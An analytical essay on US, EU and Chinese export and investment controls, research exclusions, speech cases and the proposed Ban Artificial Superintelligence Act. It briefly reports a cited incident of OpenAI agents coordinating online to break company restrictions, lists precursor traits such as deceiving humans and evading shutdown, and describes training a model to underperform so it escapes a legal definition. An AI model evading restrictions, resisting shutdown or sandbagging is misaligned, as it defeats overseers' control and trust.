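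In its explanation of the rule, BIS also claims that part of the restriction is not new. It says the words "for an entity" in section 744.23(a)(3) have covered remote use since 2023 if a Chinese company bought the chips or was the main user of the data center's computing. It advises companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. National Law Review mocks BIS's claim as the discovery of a rule that had supposedly always been there, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable. Although "for" can mean "for the benefit of", a company that read the paragraph alongside BIS's advice on cloud services had good reason to think that renting computing power was lawful. BIS would have to overcome its past advice if it tried to punish such a company.

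### An American investment rule and a Chinese export rule

Two rules outside the EAR depend more explicitly on the purpose of AI work. The first is the Treasury Department's outbound investment rule (31 CFR part 850), which took effect on January 2, 2025. It restricts American investment in companies connected to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on certain technologies.

An American may not make a covered investment in such a company if it develops an AI system that is designed exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company *intends* for such a use. Treasury also bars the investment if the company trains any AI system with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The investor must notify Treasury of the investment if the company develops a system trained with more than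 10^23 operations or, in some cases, one it intends for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

Treasury bars American investment in a Chinese AI company based on either the purpose of its system or the computing used to train it. Americans can't invest in a company that trains a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren with 2 × 10^25 operations, and Treasury doesn't have to prove that the company has a harmful purpose. They also can't invest in a company that builds a system to pick military targets, however little computing it uses.

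The knowledge standard is also broader than the EAR's because it includes what an investor could have learned through a reasonable and diligent inquiry. It is easier to demand such an inquiry of an investor, who can examine a company's plans and question its managers before investing, than of a seller of standard parts. In December 2025 Congress gave the program a statutory basis and allowed Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The existing rule remains in force until Treasury replaces it.

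China's Ministry of Commerce announced the other rule on October 9, 2025. It would require foreign companies to get Chinese licenses for certain goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology or containing Chinese rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. The ministry would generally refuse applications for military users. It would decide case by case on applications for making advanced chips and for research and development of AI with potential military uses.

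This clause is closer to a control on AI research than anything in the American rules because it lists research as an end use. But "potential" military use covers most research on general AI systems, for the same reason that BIS's phrase about potential did. The officials who review each application would make the real decision, and an applicant could not easily predict it from the text.

China has had little opportunity to apply the clause. In November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, it suspended the measure until November 10, 2026. Whether the clause applies in December 2026 depends on whether Beijing extended the suspension.

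### Purpose, customer or amount

Suppose a large data center in Japan that already has many customers orders H100s to serve a new one. The American seller knows who the new customer is and what it plans to do. The table shows when section 744.24 would require a license.

| Customer and project | Chips | License? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese retailer, product recommendations only | 1,000 | No, if the supplier reports to BIS | Purpose |
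| Chinese retailer, shopping chatbot | 1,000 | Yes | Customer and amount |
| Chinese retailer, shopping chatbot | 700 | No | Amount |
| French laboratory with no Chinese ties, a system meant to surpass people in every field | 1,000 | No | Customer |

Section 744.24 imposes no requirement on the French laboratory's seller, even though the seller knows the laboratory has announced that it wants to build superintelligence. The Chinese retailer's supplier does need a license, even though the retailer only wants to sell shoes.

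The older weapons catch-alls test purpose, but for AI training, BIS has mostly relied on facts that a company can check more easily. It uses the location of the customer's headquarters as a proxy for the customer's intentions, and the amount of computing as a proxy for the power of the model the customer might build. The outbound investment rule keeps a direct test of intended use, but only for companies with a connection to China, and it adds a computing limit that applies regardless of intent.

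A ban on superintelligence could not use the customer's nationality in this way, because its main subjects would include American companies working in the United States. Legislators could still use purpose and the amount of computing as criteria. Computing is much easier to measure than purpose, but a researcher can discover a better training method on a cluster well below BIS's threshold.

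## Do these controls reach research?

The EAR regulate technical information and software as well as goods, so a better training method and its code can need a license under the same catch-all controls as a pump. But the regulations exclude most of what scientists publish, including methods that would be valuable to anyone building a more powerful model.

### What publication changes

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. The section also exempts a manuscript or algorithm that a researcher sends to journal reviewers or the organizers of an open conference, if she intends to make it public if it is accepted. A computer scientist in Ohio can therefore send such a draft to a reviewer in Beijing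 without asking BIS for permission.

A second exclusion, for fundamental research, applies before there is a draft to send. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The results are not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. According to a bureau FAQ, the work qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

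The definition of fundamental research depends on freedom to publish, not on how abstract the work is. Research on cutting the cost of training a language model can be fundamental research, even though its practical aim means it would probably not meet the EAR's separate definition of "basic scientific research". Research at a company laboratory can qualify, as university research can, if the staff are free to publish.

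The exclusion covers research findings, not controlled information supplied for the research. If a chipmaker lends the team confidential design data, showing the data to a foreign student may require a license even if the team will publish all its findings. A sponsor may check a draft for its own secrets or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, but if the researchers let the sponsor withhold the findings themselves, the findings don't qualify for the exclusion until that restriction ends.

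BIS also makes two exceptions for published files. Encryption software stays under the EAR unless the source code is public and meets further conditions. Files stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online if a machine tool or 3D printer can use them directly to make certain firearms. BIS could in principle treat ready-to-run training code the same way, though it would face free-speech lawsuits like those the encryption rules provoked.

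### One paper, its code and its weights

Suppose three researchers in California, two Americans and an Indian citizen on a work visa, discover the method described earlier, which trains a language model to the same quality with half the computing power. They produce a paper, the training code and the weights of a model they trained to test the method.

| Item | The team publishes it without restrictions | The employer keeps it secret |
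|---|---|---|
| Paper describing the method | Not subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR as technology |
| Training code | Not subject | Subject as software |
| Model weights | Not subject | Subject, but no longer listed by name |

AI companies often publish a paper but keep the code and weights to themselves. The EAR then covers the code and weights but not the paper, because each item becomes subject to the regulations once the company decides to keep it proprietary.

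The two Americans can discuss the secret code with each other in their office without exporting anything, but showing it to their Indian colleague is a deemed export to India. BIS counts a conversation or a look at a screen as a release if it reveals controlled technology or source code, and treats the export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an Indian citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada would therefore be a deemed export to Canada.

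Even so, the team would usually need no license, because ordinary AI software is rarely on the control list and India is not under an embargo. But under the catch-alls, the Americans would need a license to show their colleague the code if they knew he would use it in a nuclear weapons project.

Model weights had their own list entry until the data-center rule removed it, Morrison Foerster reports. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry in the AI Diffusion Rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and BIS believed that no existing model met its conditions. The entry excluded published weights, as well as unpublished weights of models trained with fewer operations than the most heavily trained published model. A company that published one large model could therefore have freed rival models trained with fewer operations from the control.

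The license determines whether "open" weights count as published. A developer that lets anyone download the weights but forbids them to pass on copies has restricted further dissemination. A license that allows copying but forbids certain uses is harder to classify, because it restricts how people use the model, not who may have it.

These exclusions make sense for a regulator that wants to keep secrets from particular foreign buyers, because a license cannot stop a buyer from reading what is already public. They would work badly in a ban on superintelligence, because publication spreads one team's discovery to every other laboratory. A ban that copied them would let a company post a dangerous method online while restricting what it could show to a foreign employee.

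### Help with published knowledge

The exclusions for publication and fundamental research apply to information and software. BIS lists the activities of US persons separately, in section 734.5, without any such exclusion. This supports the view of Weinstein and Wolf at CSET that the controls on US-person support apply even if the underlying technology comes from fundamental research, is open source or is wholly foreign.

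Suppose the California team posts its paper and code, and a foreign missile program covered by section 744.6 downloads both. Nobody has broken the EAR. If an American on the team then joins a video call to adapt the code to the missile's guidance system, knowing what it is for, she needs a license, even if she tells the engineers nothing they couldn't have found in a library.

It is less clear whether posting the paper could itself count as support if she knew the missile engineers would read it. A paper addressed to everyone would not ordinarily be a contract, service or employment that assists the program, but section 744.6 has no express exception for authors. Answering the engineers' questions on a public forum would look more like a service.

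Weinstein and Wolf claim that these controls raise no "prior restraint" issue under the First Amendment. A prior restraint is a rule that blocks speech before it happens, typically by requiring official permission, and American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. CSET argues that the government is controlling what the US person does, not the information or software she releases. This argument works well for an American who arranges shipments for the missile program, but less well for the author on the video call, because all she does is talk.

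### Three cases about speech

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and learned that he needed an export license. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 in his favor. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, without firm deadlines or adequate judicial review. The opinion is not binding precedent because the court later withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before that happened.

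Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce told him that he could export a printed chapter containing code but would need a license to export an electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also makes computers do things, so the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial interest and doesn't burden speech much more than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge because the rules had since changed. BIS's current rules still treat paper and electronic copies differently, and encryption code in a printed book is outside the EAR.

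Both cases concerned the release of code, which Weinstein and Wolf can say US-person controls don't restrict. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is closer to their argument. American activists wanted to teach two foreign groups, which the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. A criminal statute prohibited "material support" to such groups, including training and expert advice. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the activists would violate the statute by communicating. It applied a more demanding test but upheld the ban as applied to them, 6–3.

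*Holder* undermines Weinstein and Wolf's reasoning more than their conclusion. The First Amendment still covers advice that is called an "activity," but the government can sometimes forbid it anyway. Their claim also concerns only prior restraint, and the *Holder* statute was a plain prohibition without a licensing system. Section 744.6 does require a license, however, and BIS's decisions are largely exempt from ordinary court review, which was one of the features that troubled the *Bernstein* panel. If the support consists of talking, a court might well find a prior restraint where Weinstein and Wolf see none. It would probably still uphold the rule against an engineer who knowingly coached a foreign missile team.

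*Holder* would give less support to a ban on research inside the United States. The Court stressed that the activists would be working with or under the direction of foreign terrorist groups, and that the statute did not restrict independent advocacy. It also said it was not suggesting Congress could extend the same ban to domestic organizations. A law that stopped an American scientist from explaining a training method to an American company would need a new justification. It would be easier to defend a law that stopped the company from running the training, because operating a data center communicates very little.

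### The conviction of John Roth

At least one professor has gone to prison for violating export law in university research. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on devices that use plasma to control airflow over a drone's wings. A local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, held the Air Force contract that paid for the work. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to project data, and in 2006 he took project documents on a trip to China.

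The university's export-control officer had told him before the trip that the project was export-controlled and that he should not take its data to China. A jury convicted him in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegal exports under the Arms Export Control Act, the law that authorizes the State Department's arms regulations. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

The Act punishes only willful violations, so Roth argued on appeal that the government had to prove he knew the data were on the US Munitions List, its list of controlled military items. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew which list or entry made it so. The officer's warning was therefore strong evidence against him.

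The case shows that an academic post gives no immunity, and that a specific warning can help prove willfulness much as an "is informed" letter would. It is a weaker precedent for dual-purpose research because the Air Force contract to develop drone technology made the military purpose plain, and the data were controlled because of what they described. The jury didn't have to decide whether Roth foresaw how someone might use a general discovery years later.

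### How Europe treats researchers

The European Commission addressed universities in Recommendation 2021/1700, its guidance on compliance programs for research involving dual-use items. The guidance is not binding, but researchers who send unlisted software or technology outside the EU must, like any exporter, notify their national authority once they are aware of a weapons use, or of an intended military end use in a country under an arms embargo.

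The Commission explained the word "aware" more fully in 2024, in separate guidelines on surveillance technology. An exporter is aware only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. But exporters must take steps to learn enough to assess the risk. If the same reading applies to research, a biologist who thinks that some army might someday use her results is not aware of a military use. She probably is aware of one if her partner in an embargoed country tells her that the country's defense ministry wants the results for a weapon.

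European controls on listed technology exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which the EU defines much as the EAR do. Basic work is hard to distinguish from applied work, so the guidance points researchers to technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from observing a basic principle to proving a system in operation. Work at the bottom of the scale is likely to be basic, and work on a prototype is likely to be applied.

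This test would suit a new alloy better than a training method. An alloy may take years to go from laboratory sample to aircraft part, and each stage looks different. An AI team can think of a method and test it on a working model the same day, so the research may pass through several levels within a week. The California team's method would probably count as applied research in Europe from its first successful test, but in the United States it would remain fundamental research as long as the team was free to publish.

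The EU is more lenient toward help with public knowledge. Its regulation also controls technical assistance, but exempts sharing public-domain information or basic scientific research. If the author on the video call were French and told the missile engineers only what was in her published paper, she might be exempt, though national law or sanctions could still stop her.

### "Reasonably anticipated" results in biology

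American policy on dangerous biological research comes closer to basing oversight on what a discovery will lead to. In May 2024 the White House published a policy on federally funded work with pathogens that someone could misuse or that could cause a pandemic. Extra review depends partly on whether scientists can reasonably anticipate certain results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment.

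The policy defines that phrase to mean that people with relevant expertise would generally expect the result with a non-trivial likelihood. They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but results that are technically possible and highly unlikely don't count. This threshold is lower than the "high probability" in the EAR, and it is objective, so a virologist who honestly failed to see an obvious danger would still be covered. The consequences are milder, since an institution that breaks the policy risks losing its federal funding, whereas a willful violation of the EAR is a crime.

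The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a disease agent more harmful in certain ways. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed that deadline, so institutions had to start applying rules that the government had already decided to change.

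Most evidence about consistency comes from the earlier framework, which used the same phrase, "reasonably anticipated," without defining it. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Health Department had set no standard for what the phrase meant and warned that researchers and funding agencies could interpret it differently.

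A 2022 experiment at Boston University had shown how such disagreements arise. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the coronavirus, and the hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice. Officials at the federal institute that funded some of the laboratory's work said they should have been told about the experiment beforehand. The university answered that the institute hadn't paid for the experiment, and that the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain, which had killed all the mice. Omicron had killed none, so whether the researchers had made a virus more dangerous depended on which parent virus the hybrid was compared with.

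The 2024 definition would not have settled that argument, because it addresses how likely a result must be but does not specify the comparison. AI researchers would face a similar problem. They could measure whether a new method made a model better at writing software, but before calling the result dangerous, they would still have to agree on which model to compare it with and how much better it had to be.

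### A bill to punish AI research

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) would penalize AI research itself. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the bill on January 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Under its central provision, a US person "may not intentionally conduct" AI research or development within China, or attempt, conspire or help someone else to do so. The ban would also cover research for, on behalf of or in collaboration with a Chinese "entity of concern", a term that includes every university and research institute organized under Chinese law.

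A second provision forbids US persons to "intentionally transfer" information about AI research to China or to such an entity. Unlike the EAR, the bill has no exclusion for published information or fundamental research. Read literally, it would punish an American who emailed a colleague in Shanghai a paper that anyone could download. A court would probably have serious First Amendment concerns about applying it that way.

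The bill also covers far more than advanced AI. Besides AI as an existing statute defines it, the bill includes any automated system or software that relies even partly on computation to "determine outcomes" or help people make decisions. That would seem to include a spreadsheet that ranks scholarship applicants.

An organization that violated the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would forfeit federal contracts, grants and licenses, and would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for three times its damages. The penalty section for research sets no prison term, but the bill adds the offense to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", so a permanent resident who broke the ban could face deportation.

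The bill requires different mental states in different parts. Anyone who "willfully" breaks its ban on importing or exporting AI technology faces the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, including prison. Its ban on investing in certain Chinese AI companies applies to those who invest "knowingly". The research provision uses "intentionally", which sounds like the most demanding of the three but may be fairly easy to prove.

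Suppose an American statistician and a colleague at a university in Beijing build a model that predicts bus delays. She intends to do the research with him but has no wish to strengthen Chinese AI. Under the bill, the government would not need to show that she had such a wish, that she foresaw any harm from the model, or what the model was for.

She might have a defense if she didn't know about the Chinese connection, for example because her co-author had named only his American employer. Courts often apply a mental-state word to each fact that makes the conduct criminal, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that she knew whom she was working with. A superintelligence ban that borrowed Hawley's wording would raise the same question about the research's contribution to superintelligence, which is much less certain than a co-author's affiliation. "Intentionally conduct research that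 contributes to superintelligence" could require the researcher to intend only the research, or to intend the contribution as well. On the first reading, the bus-delay model might be illegal if its training method later proved useful to a frontier laboratory. On the second, a researcher who sincerely wanted only to predict bus delays would be safe, but a researcher with other aims might also avoid liability by describing her work that way.

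## Could superintelligence be written into law as a prohibited end use?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence directly. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Unlike Hawley's bill, it applies whether or not a researcher has ties to China, and it covers American companies working in the United States. It also makes little use of the knowledge test that catch-all controls rely on.

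### What the bill would prohibit

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Meeting either condition is enough, so the definition covers a perfectly obedient system that outperforms people at most mental work, as well as a system that is worse than people at most things but could, for example, overthrow the federal government.

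The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01's Chinese-language report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists owning and funding one.

The bill also bans AI that shows "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples an AI's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01 also lists evading shutdown, unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves.

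A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI, generally meaning any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model.

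This is the same as the Treasury Department's investment threshold, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model exceeded it almost fourfold in 2024. Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune that model on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of its own customer correspondence. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, so the bank needs about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Meta used. The pause would apparently still forbid the fine-tuning, because the model itself is over the threshold.

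A better training method could have the opposite effect. The method described earlier, which halves the computing needed, would reduce a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations to 8 × 10^24. The developer could then train an equally capable model during the pause, at least until the secretary lowered the threshold.

Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as for a willful export violation. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the comparison is loose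 because 42 U.S.C. 2272 sets a *minimum* of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority.

### The definition changed in three weeks

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline that the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published on September 3, defined superintelligence to include AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill on September 23, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and omits the words about modification.

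The first change requires AI to do better than people, which brings the wording closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the earlier outline, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals people at most cognitive work. If Brockman was right, the earlier outline would arguably have banned a product already on sale.

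The second change opens a gap. A developer could train an extremely capable model and then train it a little more so that it fails or refuses the hardest tasks. Anyone with the weights could easily undo this. The September 3 wording plainly covered such a model. Under the later description, prosecutors would have to argue that the model exceeds human performance even though the version the company sells does not.

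### Arguments over the definition

The case for the bill rests mainly on the industry's own admissions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites AI leaders who concede that they don't fully understand their technology. It also cites the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These are reasons to want some ban, but they don't show that the bill's definition is workable.

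Landes writes that the bill needs a definition that can survive constitutional scrutiny. The most likely challenge is vagueness, because American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give ordinary people fair notice of what they forbid or that let officials enforce them arbitrarily. Both "most fields" and "human cognitive ability" could be challenged on those grounds.

Supporters can fairly reply that a system outperforming every specialist in every subject would be superintelligence on any reading. The Supreme Court held in *Holder*, a case on terrorist groups, that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't object that it is vague for others. But this argument applies only to systems far past the line, and developers need to know where the line is before they reach it. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the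 danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which also defines artificial superintelligence, partly by its ability to operate autonomously for long periods. The bill uses the definition to determine what a federal testing program assesses. An overly broad definition would do less harm there than in a criminal ban, where it could send someone to prison, because officials would only test some models unnecessarily.

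### Prospects in the new Congress

Both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill were still in committee when Democrats won the House and Senate on November 3, 2026. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda from "day 1". Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the current session ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and can redraft the definition when they do.

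The bill would still be hard to pass. Landes notes that Democrats may not unite behind 20-year prison terms and that, even with a Senate majority, the bill would face the chamber's procedural hurdles. President Trump could also veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, though, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning.

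### The bill beside an export catch-all

| Element | Weapons catch-all in the EAR | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any item subject to the EAR | Superintelligence and AI with precursor characteristics |
| What triggers it | An export, reexport or in-country transfer | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing |
| The forbidden end | Use in a weapons program or certain nuclear facilities | A level of ability |
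| Mental state | Knowledge, unless BIS has given notice | Recklessness, for a prison term |
| Permission | BIS may grant a license | None for superintelligence; approval for other advanced AI |

A legislator who preferred the catch-all design could rewrite the bill to bar anyone from supplying or using any item, including a training method, that they know will help develop superintelligence. In principle, this would not restrict ordinary research. But a superintelligence project differs from a weapons shipment in four ways, each of which changes what it means to "know" an end use.

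### The developer is its own customer

An exporter has to predict what someone else will do, but a company that trains its own models decides for itself whether to use a new method to build superintelligence. Until its directors decide, they may have a guess about what they will do, but little that resembles an exporter's knowledge of a customer's plans. Once they have decided, lawyers would call their state of mind intention.

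The EAR already contain a small version of this, as when a foreign dairy repurposes its own American pump to make nerve agent. The dairy's "knowledge" of the new end use is simply its own plan. Such cases are marginal in export law but would be the norm for AI.

Many of the procedures that support the knowledge standard therefore stop working. A seller who sees a red flag is supposed to question the customer, but a developer can only question itself. A laboratory might improve its methods for two years without deciding whether to combine them in a superintelligent system. During that time it could truthfully say it hadn't decided, and prosecutors would have no settled intention to prove.

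Conditional plans are easier to prohibit. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to kill drivers only if they resisted had the intent to kill that the statute required. By the same reasoning, a company that planned to build superintelligence as soon as a rival came close would probably count as intending to build it. A plan to proceed only if regulators first found the system safe would be harder to punish, because the condition might remove the harm the law is meant to prevent.

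A knowledge test still makes sense for outsiders who deal with a developer, such as investors, chip suppliers and cloud providers. They have to predict what the developer will do, much as an exporter has to predict what a buyer will do, and they can question the developer before going ahead. The ban on funding that HK01 describes would fit a catch-all control fairly well. A knowledge test may also suit engineers, who can know what the directors have decided without having any say in it.

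### There may be no border to cross

As Weinstein and Wolf conceded, the EAR do not reach wholly domestic work. Congress could fix this with a domestic law, probably under its power over interstate commerce. A border also provides a moment at which to test what the exporter knows, and that would be harder to replace.

BIS judges the manufacturer's knowledge at the time of export. A research project has no equivalent date. Suppose a team begins work in January on software for banks, suspects in April that its method would speed up the training of much more capable models, and by July is sure that its employer will use it that way. A pure knowledge test would require the team to stop at some point between April and July, but nothing an inspector could see would mark that point. A prosecutor would have to reconstruct from emails when the team's suspicion became awareness of a high probability.

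The Sanders-Casar bill creates such moments by requiring a plan before development and approval before deployment. The plan also records what the developer expects. If the developer lied in it, prosecutors could use 18 U.S.C. 1001, which prohibits knowingly and willfully making false statements to federal agencies, without proving what the system could eventually do. But the requirement only helps with projects large enough to need a plan, and a team can develop a training method on a small cluster.

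### An ability instead of a use

A missile program is a use of software, whereas the ability to surpass humans across most fields is a property that software has whether or not anyone runs it. To know that a system has this kind of "end use", a developer has to know how it would perform on a test.

A developer can only forecast whether a system will be superintelligent before training it, and although testing may settle the question afterward, by then the developer has already built the prohibited system. The test result also depends on how the law compares the system with humans. Suppose the law defines superintelligence as outperforming humans in most fields, and evaluators test a system in 100 fields. If it beats the average worker in 80 of them and the best specialists in 30, it is superintelligent if "human" means the average worker but falls well short if "human" means the best specialist.

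The second half of the definition raises a different problem, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. The answer also depends on circumstances, since a model that couldn't do so on an isolated computer might be able to with internet access, a bank account and a thousand copies of itself.

The precursor characteristics are easier to test and could cover weaker systems long before either half of the definition applies, but they could also be too broad. For example, a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and a coding assistant that edits its own settings modifies its functions. The final rules would need to set a threshold for each ability.

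A ban on abilities also gives up the main attraction of a catch-all control, which is that legitimate users, such as a dairy that needs pumps, can keep buying. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a hospital that built superintelligence to cure cancer would break the same law as a general who built it to win a war. In that respect the bill resembles a list-based control, but its criteria are human performance and 10^25 operations instead of a pump's alloy and flow rate.

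### A result that nobody chose

An AI company might well build superintelligence by accident while trying to make something else, which engineers don't do with missiles. It could train a larger general assistant, intending only to sell subscriptions, and find afterward that the model surpassed people in most fields. If AI systems were improving the next generation, the company's staff might not have chosen the decisive steps. Common Dreams reports that Casar stressed the bill's coverage of this kind of self-improvement.

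In such a case no one would have intended superintelligence, and perhaps no one would have known it was coming. A catch-all would not apply unless an official had sent a notice in time. The bill best covers this case through its recklessness standard. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that saw a 10 percent chance that its next model would be superintelligent would not be aware of a high probability, but a jury could find it reckless to go ahead. The industry's public warnings about losing control would be useful evidence.

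A recklessness standard has two drawbacks. First, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a laboratory that carefully estimates the danger produces evidence against itself, while one that never looks into it can claim it was unaware. The EAR address this problem by inferring knowledge from willful avoidance of facts, and BIS warns exporters against "self-blinding". An AI law would need something similar. Second, it is unclear which risks are unjustifiable. Jurors would have to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against medical research, profits and competition with China, and they could reasonably disagree. A cautious company might respond by no longer training larger general models at all. The bill's sponsors might welcome that, but the law would then be deterring more than superintelligence.

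### Biological and chemical weapons at home

Two federal criminal laws ban weapons by their purpose, whether or not anything is exported. 18 U.S.C. 175 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon", with a maximum penalty of life in prison. The law defines that phrase to include having the agent for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes".

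A second offense, added in 2001, punishes knowing possession of an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify under the circumstances. Prosecutors don't have to prove a weapons purpose, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

The chemical law, 18 U.S.C. 229, follows the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under the treaty, toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Arms-control lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A water company with a tank of chlorine satisfies it, but a man with the same tank in his apartment would have to explain why he needed that much, even if he said it was for treating his tap water.

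The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. The treaty has schedules of substances subject to declaration and inspection, and the Novichok nerve agents were not on them when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The agent still counted as a chemical weapon under the treaty because of the attackers' purpose. Member states added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2020.

These laws fit AI better than a catch-all in several ways. They cover people who make a weapon for themselves, so they address the maker's intention directly instead of treating it as knowledge of a customer. They also apply inside the country. And when a defendant's stated purpose is doubtful, prosecutors can measure the type and quantity of what the defendant has against that purpose. A company that trained a model with 10^26 operations and claimed to be planning delivery routes would have as much difficulty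 justifying the quantity as the man with the chlorine.

### Where the purpose test fails

The test of quantity mostly fails for general AI systems. A company that only sells a chatbot may also use very large amounts of computing, so a laboratory with a hidden aim would look much like its competitors. The Soviet Union exploited a similar overlap in biology. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which also uses a purpose test, and then ran a vast weapons program partly through Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines.

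A deeper problem is that a superintelligence project can have an entirely peaceful purpose. Its founders may sincerely want to cure diseases, which would be a defense under a rule modeled on section 175. Supporters of a ban believe the system would be dangerous whatever its makers wanted. The smallpox statute, 18 U.S.C. 175c, is a closer precedent for their view. It forbids anyone to make or possess the virus for any purpose without authority from the health secretary, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. But nobody has a marker for superintelligence comparable to the statute's definition of the virus, which covers viruses that cause human smallpox and derivatives of the main strain that contain more than 85 percent of a smallpox virus's gene sequence.

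Broad purpose laws also depend on restraint in how they are applied. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, smeared irritating chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, whose wording covered her conduct. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six reasoned that Congress had not clearly meant a law about chemical warfare to reach a local assault.

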